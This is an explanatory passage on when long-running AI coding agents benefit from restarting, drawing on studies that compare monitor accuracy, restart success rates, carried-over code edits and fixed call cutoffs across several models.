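In a long task, an agent may have to decide whether to start again before it knows that the current run has failed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that the benefit of restarting depends on how often restarts succeed as well as how accurately failure is predicted. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would fail, and a monitor with 90% accuracy stops 45 of them but also stops 5 that would have succeeded. If a restart never works, the agent loses 5 successes. If a restart works 10% of the time, gains and losses cancel. If it works 80% of the time, the agent gains 36 successes and loses 1.

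Wang and colleagues found the same tradeoff in 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. A more sensitive setting of their monitor stopped 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes, so the success rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

The second method also started a new conversation, but it offered the agent the code edits from the stopped run, which the agent could inspect, apply or ignore. This rescued 33 failures and lost 7 successes, a net gain of 5.2 points. It used 43.8% more tokens than ordinary runs, while restarting from scratch used 18.2% more. The method let the old run finish its current series of edits before saving them. Saving them immediately raised the share of lost successes from 8.8% to 18.8%.

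A fixed cutoff can't replace this kind of judgment. Jain and Vedam gave agents 30 model calls for each of seven software issues and calculated the effect of restarting any run still unfinished after 16. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting raised the success rate by 2.3 points, but the gain came from a single failed run and disappeared when they added 12 new issues for that model. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, restarting lowered the rate by 42.3 points, because many of its solutions came after the 16th call.

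Another experiment cleared Luna's conversation but kept its edits, on four issues where Luna tended to get stuck producing invalid commands. None of the 20 runs succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the change, and the average cost rose by 56.7%. Combining the patches from these failed runs didn't solve any of the issues either. Luna could rarely solve these issues in any condition, so a new start had little chance of success.
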